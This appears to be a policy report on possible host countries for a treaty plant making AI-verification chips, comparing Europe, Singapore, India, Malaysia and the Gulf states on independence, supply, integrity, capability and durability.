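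On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims from its Dongguan lawsuit. In one, Wingtech demanded all the shares in Nexperia's main Dutch company for nothing if the Dutch investigation went ahead. Most breaches of the ruling carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to its statement in Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

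The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to take a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese subsidiaries while outsiders took control of the rest. The officials deny trying to divide the business, but say the Chinese subsidiaries have in effect already separated from it. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace what it lost.

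How much the US influenced this is unclear. The Dutch order came one day after the US rule, and American officials had already asked for Zhang's removal. But the wafer orders alone would have given a court grounds to step in, and the Dutch government says it acted because of Zhang's conduct. The Dutch probably had their own reasons, which the US rule made urgent. China has little reason to care which mattered more, since a Chinese owner lost control of a European chip company either way.

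Nexperia differs from a treaty plant because it had a Chinese parent on a US blacklist and a chief executive with a competing interest, and no treaty obliged anyone to keep it running. Ownership by an international organisation would remove the first two problems. Splitting production between countries is a more general risk. China could stop Nexperia's exports because the last stage of production was in China, and the Dutch side could stop the wafers because the first stage was outside China. Both halves eventually found substitutes. A verification-chip plant could not do this as easily, because its chips would no longer be trustworthy if they used wafers or packaging plants that the inspectors had never approved.

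### What each government could do, and how quickly

| Government | What it could do to a European chip firm | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Freeze company decisions, or refuse export licences | One day for a ministerial order |
| United States | Add the firm to the Entity List, or refuse licences for tools and parts | Immediate, without notice |
| China | Ban exports from the firm's Chinese sites, or withhold materials | Four days in the Nexperia case |
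| European Union | Put European orders first during a declared chip crisis | Probably weeks, since member states must vote |

Other European governments have powers like the Dutch minister's. In April 2022 Germany used its foreign trade law to put Gazprom Germania, the German subsidiary of Russia's state gas company, under a public trustee. A treaty would have to exempt the plant from such laws, because the host government's good intentions at signing would not bind a later minister.

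The EU's power to redirect production comes from its 2023 Chips Act. Once the member states declare a crisis, the European Commission can require some subsidised plants to fill priority orders ahead of their existing contracts. The Commission made this a condition of public aid for ESMC and for a new line at Premstätten. The European Parliament's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed a replacement law on 3 June 2026, which would retain monitoring and crisis response as one of its three pillars. The Parliament's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) notes that the Commission's supporting study named dependence on other countries and poor crisis preparation as core problems. The EU makes less than 10% of the world's chips, so in a shortage European carmakers would press hard for any available production line. A plant that took no EU subsidy would be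 less exposed to priority orders.

European export rules are also looser for the United States than for China. Many products that use cryptography are on the EU's list of dual-use goods. A general EU licence lets companies send most listed goods to the United States without applying for each sale, but it does not cover China. A German or Austrian plant might therefore need its government's permission for every Chinese order but almost no American ones. The EU could fix this with a special licence for treaty chips, and China would be sensible to insist on one before the plant opened.

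Investment screening would make joint ownership difficult. In 2022 Germany blocked the sale of a Dortmund chip plant to a Swedish company with a Chinese parent, even though the plant used old technology. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to make screening compulsory in every member state for sensitive sectors, including semiconductors. A consortium with a large Chinese shareholder would probably fail such a review unless the treaty itself allowed the investment.

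### The case for Europe

The best argument for a European plant is that Europe already has much of what a treaty would need. Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics are among the largest makers of security chips for passports and bank cards, and independent European laboratories have tested such chips against attack for decades. Refitting part of a working plant would be faster and cheaper than building one in a country without chipmaking experience.

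IHP has published the process design kit for its 130-nanometre process. A process design kit is a set of files describing what a fab can make and how its transistors behave, and foundries normally share it with chip designers only under secrecy agreements. With IHP's public kit, engineers in the United States and China could check a layout against the same rules, using open design software. A German research project has already used the kit and open software to make a prototype security chip. The kit does not disclose every manufacturing step, and IHP is far too small to make enough chips for a treaty, but a larger plant could publish its kit too.

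Both powers could also take complaints to European courts. Even in the Nexperia case, the Amsterdam court left ownership with Wingtech's subsidiary and let it keep one share so that it could attend shareholder meetings and see company information. According to Wingtech, the court refused some of Nexperia's requests in November 2026. The case also shows the limits of this protection, since Wingtech has been without control for more than a year and the investigators may not have reported yet. A treaty that relied on ordinary courts would need much faster procedures for a halted shipment.

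European firms may also seem more neutral than American ones. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that buyers wary of tracking features in American chips might turn to suppliers in France, Germany, the Netherlands or Israel. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s device that encrypted calls but gave the US government access to the keys. European and Asian companies responded by marketing alternatives on privacy grounds. But this argument is about commercial customers, and a Chinese security service looking for a backdoor would be harder to satisfy than a buyer who wants to avoid an American tracking feature.

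Another argument for Austria is that China already knows it as a diplomatic host. Austria hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency and the preparatory body for the nuclear test-ban treaty, and China sends inspectors and diplomats to Vienna.

### Why Beijing might refuse

Most of the plants in the table are in countries with a treaty obligation to defend the United States. NATO's leaders called China a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war in Ukraine at their 2024 summit, and the EU has sanctioned Chinese companies for supplying Russia. EU sanctions need the consent of every member state, so Austria could have vetoed these sanctions but did not.

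Europe's dependence on Washington would worry China at least as much as its alliances. The Netherlands limits where ASML can sell its machines, partly under American pressure, and in the Nexperia dispute the Dutch government had to wait for the United States and China to settle the export ban. The EU has also joined Pax Silica, which the United States launched. CEPA pointed out that Germany, France and Italy had no seats of their own at the launch, which might have suggested some distance from Washington before the EU joined.

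A Chinese negotiator could also point to Nexperia, where a European government took control of company decisions overnight and a court has kept the Chinese owner, Wingtech, out ever since. Wingtech calls the officials' proposals "expropriation" and blames them on discrimination against Chinese investors. The negotiator could ask what would stop a host country from replacing a treaty plant's Chinese managers in the same way.

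Verification would require China to trust European chipmakers much more than ordinary trade does. Europeans could point out that China buys their chips in huge numbers, and that STMicroelectronics even has some of its chips made by a Chinese foundry. But China can replace an unreliable car-chip supplier, whereas a compromised verification chip could expose the inside of a military data centre.

China would probably refuse a European plant, but it might accept one if Chinese engineers worked on the line, Chinese laboratories took apart their own samples, and finished chips were already in storage on Chinese territory under joint seal. These safeguards would reduce how much China had to trust the host country. They would also make the plant's location matter less, so China could reasonably ask why it should be in Europe at all.

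### Do Austria and Switzerland differ enough?

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence so far, for a plant with joint oversight making simple devices.

| Condition | Germany or the Netherlands | Austria | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak: NATO members, with leading plants under foreign owners | Partial: no alliance, but EU sanctions and trade rules apply | Partial: its own trade law, but the Crypto AG record counts against it |
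| Supply | Fails without stockpiles | Fails without stockpiles | Fails without stockpiles |
| Integrity | Possible, if China trusts the host to leave inspectors alone | Possible, with long experience of hosting inspectorates | Possible, with more suspicion to overcome |
| Capability | Strong, down to 22 nm in volume | Partial, at 180 nm | Weak, with one small line |
| Durability | Weak in a US-China crisis | Partial | Partial |

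Building the plant in Austria or Switzerland instead of Germany would not reduce its dependence on American and Japanese toolmakers, because a plant in Premstätten or Marin uses the same tools as one in Dresden.

Neutrality would help most in a war. A conflict over Taiwan would not automatically involve NATO, whose defence clause covers attacks on members' territory in Europe and North America. But Germany would be free to help the United States and would face strong pressure to do so. Austria and Switzerland, as neutrals, could not take part, and under the Hague rule of equal treatment, any limits they put on private exports of military goods would have to apply to both sides. Lawyers could argue about whether a verification chip counts as a military good, so the treaty should explicitly apply the rule to these chips.

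In peacetime, Austria differs less from Germany than its neutrality suggests, because both apply the same EU export rules, sanctions and emergency powers over chip supply. Austria cannot waive these for a treaty on its own. Switzerland can set its own trade policy and has had a free-trade agreement with China since 2014, but it has to negotiate with the United States without the EU's backing. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, and it agreed to lower the rate to 15% only in November, after Swiss companies had promised large investments in America.

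Austria therefore differs enough from Germany to be worth proposing, mainly because it is legally neutral and has experience with inspectorates. It is also the only neutral country in Europe with a suitable logic plant under local control. Switzerland's legal position is slightly better, but it would need a new or much larger plant and a convincing answer on Crypto AG. China would probably accept either country more readily as one of several sources than as the only one, because it could then compare the European chips with others made where Washington has less influence.

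## Could Singapore host production?

Singapore has many more suitable chip plants than Austria or Switzerland, and several already run the older nodes that a simple verification chip needs. But foreign companies own the main plants, and the government owns no production fab. China is Singapore's largest trading partner, but Singapore lets American forces use its bases. China might therefore accept a Singaporean plant in calm times and stop trusting it in a crisis over Taiwan.

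### Who owns the fabs

Chipmaking accounts for 6% of Singapore's economy and more than 35,000 jobs, according to *Semiconductor in Singapore* by the Economic Development Board (EDB), the government agency that recruits foreign investors.

| Operator | Owner | Nodes and wafer size | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | US-based company; Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund held about 81% in its 2025 annual report | 180 to 40 nm, 200 and 300 mm | About 1.17 million 300 mm and 690,000 200 mm wafers a year |
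| UMC | Listed Taiwanese company | Down to 22 nm, 300 mm | Over 1 million wafers a year |
| SSMC | NXP (Netherlands) 61.2%, TSMC (Taiwan) 38.8% | Down to 140 nm, 200 mm | In production since 2000 |
| VSMC | Vanguard (Taiwan) 60%, NXP 40% | 130 to 40 nm, 300 mm | 44,000 wafers a month by 2029 |
| Micron | Listed US company | Memory chips, 300 mm | Three fabs, with a $24 billion fab under construction |

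GlobalFoundries could probably make a 65-nanometre security chip soonest. Its annual report lists Singapore as the only site where the company makes standard digital chips at 55 to 90 nanometres. The capacity figures date from 2023, when GlobalFoundries opened a $4 billion expansion and Tech Wire Asia's *GlobalFoundries unveils Singapore's most advanced chip facility to date* gave the output of its older fabs. The US government has agreed to give the company up to $1.5 billion for its American plants. The company is also working with a foundry in China to serve Chinese customers, which might make its processes more familiar to Chinese inspectors.

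UMC says its 22- and 28-nanometre processes are the most advanced that any foundry runs in Singapore, and a guarantee processor might need them. UMC's board approved more cleanroom space in Singapore in July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's UMC raises 2026 capex, expands Singapore and Taiwan fabs* (2026).

VSMC opened its first fab in September 2026 and plans to start volume production in early 2027 (Oh, 2026, *VSMC opens US$7.8 billion chip fab in Singapore*). Customers have already booked all its capacity, and the owners are considering a second fab (Chen, 2026, *VSMC Singapore fab fully booked as VIS weighs Fab 2*). When NXP announced the venture, it said that VSMC would license its processes from TSMC and that the partners needed approvals from Taiwan, Singapore and other governments (NXP, *VSMC to begin construction of 300mm fab in second half of 2024*). A treaty organisation that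 wanted to take over part of the plant might have to negotiate with all these companies and governments.

Micron's fabs are a poor fit because memory chips need a different process from digital logic. China would probably also reject them, since its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron products in 2023, citing security risks.

### What the state could offer

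The Singaporean government once had stakes in two of these businesses. Its investment company Temasek controlled Chartered Semiconductor but sold it to Abu Dhabi in 2009, and Chartered's fabs became part of GlobalFoundries. EDB's investment arm sold its shares in SSMC to NXP and TSMC in 2006. According to Microwave Journal's *NXP Semiconductors raises stake in SSMC*, NXP paid about $113 million to raise its holding by 10.7 percentage points, which implies SSMC was worth just over $1 billion.

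The state still has research lines, but these have the same drawbacks as Europe's. It can offer money, trained workers and land, but it cannot order a foreign chipmaker to take part. It already leases GlobalFoundries the land under the company's fabs there. *Inside VSMC's Singapore fab* (Ho, 2026) reports that Singapore tried to attract a TSMC fab and TSMC declined.

Renting capacity would be much faster than building a plant, because a treaty needs so few wafers. A 300-millimetre wafer yields about 2,300 working chips of 25 square millimetres each, so four million chips would take about 1,750 wafers, or little more than a day of VSMC's planned output. At 25 wafers to a carrier, observers would have to follow 70 carriers through the fab for several weeks, while thousands of wafers for other customers moved through the same machines. Those customers might object to American and Chinese inspectors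 near their products. A small separate line on state land would be easier to guard, but it would cost more and take years to build.

Singapore also has packaging plants, so a treaty could keep production in one country instead of splitting it between countries, as Nexperia did. One of the best-known packaging companies, STATS ChipPAC, has belonged to China's JCET since 2015, when Temasek sold its controlling stake. The United States probably wouldn't trust JCET to package the chips, just as China probably wouldn't trust GlobalFoundries to make them, so a secured packaging line beside the fab would still be necessary.

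### Military ties with Washington, trade with Beijing

Singapore hedges between the United States and China, and has never promised to stay neutral in a war. Under a 1990 agreement, renewed in 2019 until 2035, it lets American forces use its air and naval bases. An American naval command in Singapore organises supplies and repairs for US warships in the region. The two countries are not treaty allies, so neither is obliged to defend the other. A month after the 2019 renewal, Singapore signed an expanded defence cooperation agreement with China, covering exercises and exchanges.

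American companies are the largest foreign investors in Singapore, and Singapore is one of the largest foreign investors in China. Singapore has free-trade agreements with both countries. Its leaders say they do not want to choose between the two powers and judge each issue by Singapore's interests. This position allows Singapore to act against a great power, as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine.

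In March 2022 Singapore banned exports to Russia of military goods and of listed electronics, computers and information-security products. It also restricted dealings with four Russian banks. Singapore rarely imposes sanctions without a decision by the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Ministers said they were defending a principle on which Singapore's own security depends, that large countries must not invade small ones. No other Southeast Asian government imposed comparable sanctions.

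The Russian case matters to China because a verification chip uses encryption and might fall into one of the categories that Singapore banned. China could reasonably fear a similar ban if it attacked Taiwan. But Singapore would have stronger reasons to hold back, because it does not recognise Taiwan as a state and trades far more with China than it did with Russia.

China has put pressure on Singapore too. In November 2016, Hong Kong customs officers seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from an exercise in Taiwan. China objected to Singapore's military ties with Taiwan. Singapore said the vehicles were state property and so immune from seizure, and asked Hong Kong to return them. Hong Kong returned them after about two months, and Singapore kept training in Taiwan.

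Pax Silica is not binding, and joining it changed little in Singapore's law. But joining gave China another reason to see Singapore as part of an American group, especially since, as CEPA points out, Singapore controls no significant chokepoint in the AI supply chain. Singapore has also signed the San Francisco Declaration, and as of late October it had not joined China's WAICO. Neither Pax Silica nor the declaration exempted Singapore from the November 2026 US licensing rule for advanced AI chips.

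### The server prosecution

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. By November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and four companies, and press reports mentioned no verdict.

According to Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026), prosecutors allege that executives of a group of companies called Aperia lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by saying that an Aperia company would be the end user of their servers. Preliminary investigations found that Singapore-based companies had exported Dell and Super Micro servers to Malaysia. Some defendants also face money-laundering charges. The latest defendant, a company director, faces 41 charges over 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

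Accounts differ on how the case began. Chua writes that the police acted on an anonymous tip-off. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) links the case to a US investigation into whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through other countries, including Singapore.

American suspicion had grown because Nvidia attributed 22% of one quarter's sales to Singapore in its accounts. The minister Tan See Leng told Parliament on 18 February 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia had billed the other sales attributed to Singapore to companies there but shipped the products elsewhere. He also said that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but would not condone companies that used their links with Singapore to evade them.

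The charges fit that policy. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act mainly covers goods on lists agreed by international groups of exporting countries, while the limits on selling AI chips to China are unilateral US rules. Prosecutors therefore accused the defendants of lying to suppliers, which is a crime under Singaporean law wherever the servers ended up. The police promised to act against those who "violate our laws" and did not present the case as enforcement of US rules.

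In practice, the difference can be small. American export rules lead suppliers to ask who will use their products, and a buyer in Singapore who lies to them may be committing fraud. If the managers of a verification-chip plant promised an American toolmaker not to supply certain Chinese customers and secretly broke the promise, they too could be prosecuted in Singapore. If they told their suppliers the truth and shipped to China, they would not face these fraud charges, but the United States could still cut off their tools.

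The prosecution might not convince China that Singapore is even-handed. Singapore says it will not enforce an American embargo as such, which is encouraging for a treaty plant. But its police investigated a trade that worried Washington, and Chinese officials may see little difference between enforcing American rules and punishing people who lie to get around them. The case would be more convincing if Singapore had also brought a similar prosecution over goods that China wanted to control.

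### How Singapore meets the five conditions

Singapore's independence is partial. Renting capacity from GlobalFoundries would leave an American company in charge of production, while renting from UMC or VSMC would put Taiwanese managers in charge. Ownership by a treaty organisation would solve this problem, but Singapore's intelligence ties would remain. In 2013 Australian newspapers, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that Singapore helped Western agencies tap undersea cables. After the Crypto AG case, China would have to take such reports seriously. A treaty plant would also need an exemption from a 2024 law that lets Singapore's government approve senior appointments at companies it considers critical to national security and, in some circumstances, take control of them.

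Singapore, like Europe, fails the supply condition without stockpiles. It makes about a fifth of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to EDB, but much of this comes from American companies such as Applied Materials and KLA. The US government could stop them from serving a Singaporean plant, even one near their own factories. Local repairs might help the plant last longer. EDB's *What makes Singapore a prime location for semiconductor companies driving innovation* describes a Singaporean firm that uses 3D printing to help GlobalFoundries repair equipment faster. That falls well short of replacing a vendor's software or specialised parts.

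Joint oversight could protect the integrity of production, although American and Chinese intelligence services would both have opportunities to compromise it. In 2020 a Singaporean, Dickson Yeo, pleaded guilty in an American court to working for Chinese intelligence. UMC's and VSMC's fabs are in the east of the island, as is the naval base that American warships use, so the United States might also object to Chinese inspectors living and working nearby.

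Singapore has strong chipmaking capability, clearly ahead of Austria's. It can make simple devices at 65 nanometres in any quantity a treaty is likely to need, and has a 22-nanometre process for more complex ones.

Durability is the weakest of the five. In a war over Taiwan, the US Navy would probably want to use Singapore's bases, and China would press Singapore to refuse. UMC and VSMC might also lose contact with their owners and engineers in Taiwan. A separate plant with its own staff and a large stock of finished chips would be less vulnerable, but it would still depend on a government facing demands from both sides.

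### Would dependence on trade make Singapore a better host?

Singapore's trade is worth about three times its annual output, so it has an unusually strong interest in being known for keeping agreements. If its government let one side tamper with verification chips, companies and governments could start to doubt its ports, banks and courts as well. Any gain from cheating would be small by comparison. Singapore has also hosted meetings between governments that distrust each other, including those between the leaders of China and Taiwan in 2015 and between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un in 2018.

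This is a good reason to expect Singapore to guard the plant carefully against subversion. It is a much weaker reason to expect Singapore to keep the plant running under threat from a large trading partner, because its economy depends on trade. If the plant sold four million chips a year at $20 each, it would earn $80 million. Singapore's existing chip industry contributes more than $30 billion a year to its economy and relies on American tools, so the government would not willingly risk that industry to protect the plant.

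Singapore's good relations with the United States give it limited protection from American economic pressure. In April 2025 the United States imposed a 10% tariff on Singaporean goods, despite a free-trade agreement and an American trade surplus. China could also threaten Singapore's trade, which might make Singapore's government more reluctant to side openly with the United States. The armoured vehicles case suggests that Singapore will hold to a position it considers lawful, at least when doing so causes it little harm.

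A treaty could build on that habit by making equal supply a duty under Singaporean law and letting courts order the release of delayed shipments. Such a law would help against a request to withhold chips from China. But if Washington told American companies to stop servicing the plant's machines, production could stop even if Singapore kept all its promises.

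## Could India, Malaysia or a Gulf state host production?

Malaysia could host a verification-chip plant sooner than India or the Gulf states. It already has logic fabs and a large packaging industry, and it trades heavily with both the United States and China. India has one small state-owned fab and a much larger one under construction, but China would probably reject it as a host because of the two countries' border dispute. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have money and energy but no commercial logic fab, and their leading AI companies gave up Chinese technology to get American chips.

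| Plant | Owner | What it makes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCL, Mohali, India | Indian government | 180 nm logic, 200 mm wafers | Running on a very small scale, with an upgrade planned |
| Tata, Dholera, India | Tata Electronics | 90 and 55 nm at first, then 28 nm, 300 mm wafers | Under construction, with commercial production due in mid-2028 |
| CG Semi, Sanand, India | Mostly CG Power, an Indian company | Packaging and testing only | Running since July 2026 |
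| SilTerra, Kulim, Malaysia | DNeX (Malaysia) 60%, a Beijing fund 40% in 2021 | Logic at about 180 to 110 nm, 200 mm wafers | Running |
| X-FAB Sarawak, Kuching, Malaysia | Listed Belgian company | Mainly 350 and 180 nm, 200 mm wafers | Running |
| Infineon, Kulim, Malaysia | Listed German company | Power chips | Running, with a new fab since 2024 |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | None | None | Talks and design programmes only |

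### India's old fab and its new one

The Semi-Conductor Laboratory (SCL) at Mohali, in northern India, belongs to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. It has made chips since 1983 and now mainly serves space, defence and medical users, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Semicon, Israel's Tower in Race for ₹4,000-Crore Revamp Bid*. Its process is as old as the one at Premstätten in Austria. Machinist's *SCL issues tender for Rs 4000 crore semiconductor facility upgrade* (2025) put SCL's output at 700 wafers a month, with a plan to reach 1,500. Making the 36,000 wafers needed for four million simple chips would take SCL more than four years at the lower rate and two years at the higher one, even if it made nothing for other customers.

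India is spending about $505 million to upgrade SCL, its state-run chip plant in Mohali, and the plant will stay fully government-operated, according to DIGITIMES's *India's state-run chip fab upgrade puts public-sector model to the test*. Digital India's *Government of India to invest ₹4,500 crore for modernization of SCL Mohali* repeats the promise not to privatise it. The news site Channeliam reports that Tata, the Indian firm Cyient and the Singapore arm of Applied Materials won the contracts, and that SCL is supposed to move to processes between 65 and 28 nanometres.

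The minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has spoken of increasing wafer production 100-fold. That would mean 70,000 wafers a month, more than India's new $11 billion fab is supposed to make, so the figure is hard to take literally. In a statement to India's parliament, *Regarding need for financial audit and modernization of Semi Conductor Laboratory*, Tewari complained of decades of losses and repeated delays in upgrading the plant.

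Because the Indian state owns SCL, the treaty's members would not have to negotiate with a foreign chipmaker. But SCL makes chips for the Indian armed forces, and Tower Semiconductor of Israel helps run and maintain its production line on site. India would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into such a plant, and China would hesitate to trust its chips.

Tata Electronics is building the new fab at Dholera, in the western state of Gujarat, with technology from PSMC, a Taiwanese foundry. Inc42's *Tata’s Dholera Plant Likely To Roll Out India’s First Chip* said the plant would process up to 50,000 wafers a month and produce its first chip by the end of 2026. TrendForce's *Tata’s India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026) says commercial production should now begin in mid-2028, about a year and a half later than planned, and mainly at 90 nanometres. Tata's holding company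 had earlier said production would start at 28 nanometres, though Tata Electronics says it always meant to begin with 55 and 90. In September Vaishnaw still expected the first wafer in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026).

An older process suits verification chips well. A chip that takes up 25 square millimetres at 65 nanometres would take up about 48 square millimetres at 90 nanometres, and four million of them would fit on roughly 3,400 of Dholera's 300-millimetre wafers. That is about two days of the fab's output at full capacity.

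Tata Electronics' plant at Dholera will depend on foreign suppliers from the start. ASML is providing lithography technology. Webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026) lists the other partners, including Fujifilm and Sumitomo Chemical of Japan for materials and Kelington of Malaysia for infrastructure. Nexperia, whose court-appointed managers are fighting its Chinese owner, is also preparing to have transistors made at Dholera, so Beijing is unlikely to regard the plant as a neutral supplier.

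India's packaging industry is further along. A new $870 million plant at Sanand will initially package 200 million chips a year, according to Stan (2026) in *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat*. By September, five of the twelve projects in India's chip programme were in commercial production, according to Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (2026). None of the five can be making wafers on a commercial scale, since Dholera will be the country's first commercial fab. In July the cabinet approved new chip incentives worth roughly $14 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Electronics to Start India's First Chip Fab With 90nm Technology*.

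### India's quarrel with China

India and China fought a war over their Himalayan border in 1962 and have never agreed where it runs. In June 2020 a clash in the Galwan valley killed 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers. India then banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps, and its phone companies built their 5G networks without Huawei. India had already begun requiring government approval for investment from neighbouring countries. The two governments agreed on border patrols in October 2024 and restored direct flights a year later, but large forces remain near the frontier.

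India has a long tradition of non-alignment and does not let Washington dictate its policy. It kept buying Russian oil in 2025 even after the United States raised its tariff on Indian goods to 50%, half of it as a penalty for those purchases. But its recent choices on technology have favoured the American side. *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (Roy, 2026) reports that India signed the Pax Silica declaration on 20 February 2026, as tensions over tariffs and energy eased. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, had expected India to join, but not so quickly. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* reports that India has also signed the San Francisco Declaration.

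India has stayed out of WAICO, China's AI cooperation organisation. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security concerns and India's other partnerships as possible reasons, and warns that India could lose influence over international AI rules.

Indian officials worry about dependence on the United States too. In June they said Washington had promised them continued access to AI after restrictions involving the American developer Anthropic, according to *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026). A promise like that would not stop a later administration from withholding tools or parts from an Indian fab.

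China's main objection would be to India itself. India does better on independence than any other candidate considered so far, because neither the United States nor China could easily give orders to a nuclear-armed country of more than 1.4 billion people. But India has its own reasons to spy on Chinese military data centres, and a rigged verification chip would let it do so. Joint oversight would reduce the risk, but China would be relying on Indian security services not to interfere with it.

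An Indian plant might still be useful as a second source. If the treaty used chips from several countries, India could make the ones for data centres outside China, and inspectors could compare them with chips made elsewhere. China would have to trust the Indian chips' evidence about American data centres, but that is easier to accept than having the chips in its own.

### Malaysia's working plants

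Malaysia handles about 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing. Intel opened a plant in Penang in 1972 and many other companies followed, so the country has decades of experience in these stages, which European chipmakers mostly send to Asia. Malaysia could make, cut, package and test the treaty's wafers without sending them abroad, although the chips and their keys would still need a secured line.

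Malaysia's most suitable fab is SilTerra's, at Kulim in the north. According to The Vibes' *DNeX, China-based CGP Fund buy SilTerra for RM273 mil cash* (2021), the government founded the company in 1995 as a strategic national interest, and it was losing money by the time it was sold. SilTerra makes chips to other firms' designs on 200-millimetre wafers and can process roughly 40,000 wafers a month. At 130 nanometres, four million simple chips would occupy the line for about two weeks.

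X-FAB runs another 200-millimetre fab at Kuching, in the Malaysian state of Sarawak. The state government started it as a company called 1st Silicon, which merged with X-FAB in 2006. Its processes are no newer than SCL's, but it makes far more chips. Its Belgian parent would make China somewhat harder to persuade, for the same reasons as with a European plant, though the fab's buildings and workers are under Malaysian law.

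Infineon opened its new Kulim fab in August 2024 as part of a plan to invest up to €7 billion there. The fab makes silicon carbide power chips and would need new equipment and a new process to make digital logic. It would help a treaty mainly indirectly, by bringing more engineers and equipment services to the town where SilTerra already operates.

### Who owns SilTerra?

In July 2021 DNeX, a listed Malaysian technology and energy company, completed its purchase of 60% of SilTerra from Khazanah, Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund (The Star, *DNeX completes buying 60% stake in Silterra*, 2021). The Beijing Integrated Circuit Advanced Manufacturing and High-End Equipment Equity Investment Fund Center (CGP Fund) acquired the other 40%. This stake is probably linked to the Chinese state, since Beijing's city government has backed similar chip funds since 2013. DNeX's *Dagang NeXchange Berhad Annual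 Report 2023* still described SilTerra as a 60%-owned subsidiary, with the fund as DNeX's partner in the purchase. Ownership may have changed since then, so negotiators would have to check it before relying on the plant.

SilTerra's mixed Malaysian and Chinese ownership could make the plant easier for China to accept. Its Chinese investors would already know the plant and its managers and could vouch for them in China, which nobody could do for GlobalFoundries. The Malaysian majority owners would keep the Chinese investors from running the plant.

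American officials would see the Chinese fund's 40% stake in SilTerra as a way for China to place people in the company, learn the designs and study the inspection system, none of which requires majority control. The stake could also put the plant's supplies at risk. It would not trigger the suspended US affiliates rule, which has a 50% threshold, even if the United States put the fund on the Entity List. But if a listed fund raised its stake to 50%, the rule could apply to SilTerra, as it did to Nexperia, and cut off its supplies. American toolmakers might be cautious about supplying the plant well before that.

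The treaty members could avoid the problem by buying the company. All of SilTerra sold for RM273 million in 2021, or about $65 million. The buyers also promised to invest at least another RM200 million, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners (2021), the law firm that advised the fund. The purchase price was less than 1% of what Tata plans to spend at Dholera. That price reflected years of losses, and the owner would ask for more if it knew that two great powers wanted the plant. Even so, buying an old fab could cost a small fraction of building a new one. But the members would inherit machines and staff with a long history that neither side had supervised, and the company was partly Chinese-owned for at least two years of it.

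### Malaysia's rules on American AI chips

Malaysian data centres have grown quickly, and American officials suspect that some accelerators sent there end up in China. On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The trade ministry based the rule on a part of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that can apply to goods that are not on Malaysia's control list if the exporter knows or suspects they will be misused.

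Malaysia's permit rule singles out high-performance AI chips of American origin, so it does not cover a 65-nanometre verification chip on its own. The permit would matter if workers in Malaysia attached verification chips to American accelerators before sending them on, and the Malaysian government could use the same part of the law against other unlisted goods. Chinese officials would find it harder to dismiss this licence as ordinary law enforcement, because it directly serves a US policy, whereas Singapore has so far relied on fraud law against people who lie to suppliers.

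Malaysia has yielded to American concerns in other ways. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install servers with Huawei's AI accelerators on a national scale. The ministry withdrew her remarks within about a day, after they drew attention in Washington. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States in which it promised to cooperate on export controls and to stop Malaysian companies from undermining them. China said it had grave concerns about the agreement. If Malaysia kept those promises in full, a treaty plant would need an exemption to ship chips that US controls covered.

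Malaysia recognises only sanctions approved by the UN Security Council, and it imposed none of its own on Russia. In January 2025 it became a partner of BRICS, the group that includes China, Russia and India. It has a dispute with China in the South China Sea, where Chinese coastguard ships patrol near Malaysian gas fields, but it has handled this quietly and kept drilling. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes how Southeast Asian governments must decide whose technology to build on and how to stop smugglers from diverting restricted chips. Malaysia has tried to accommodate Washington on smuggling while still buying from both the United States and China. This is reasonable for a hedging state, but the United States could use licences to put slow pressure on a treaty plant there, as it did with Austria.

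### Gulf money without Gulf fabs

Abu Dhabi owns a great deal of chipmaking capacity through GlobalFoundries, but all of it is abroad. Around 2010 the emirate planned to open a fab at home within about five years, then dropped the idea.

Interest in Gulf fabs returned with the AI boom. TSMC and Samsung each discussed building large plants in the UAE in 2024, and TSMC's talks continued in 2025, this time with American officials involved. Neither company has committed to building. Fabs need large amounts of very pure water, which the Gulf would have to make from seawater, and few local engineers have experience running a fab. American officials also worried that advanced chips made there could reach China. A fab for simple security chips would be far smaller than the plants under discussion, and cheap energy and state funding would go further, but TSMC has less commercial reason to build one.

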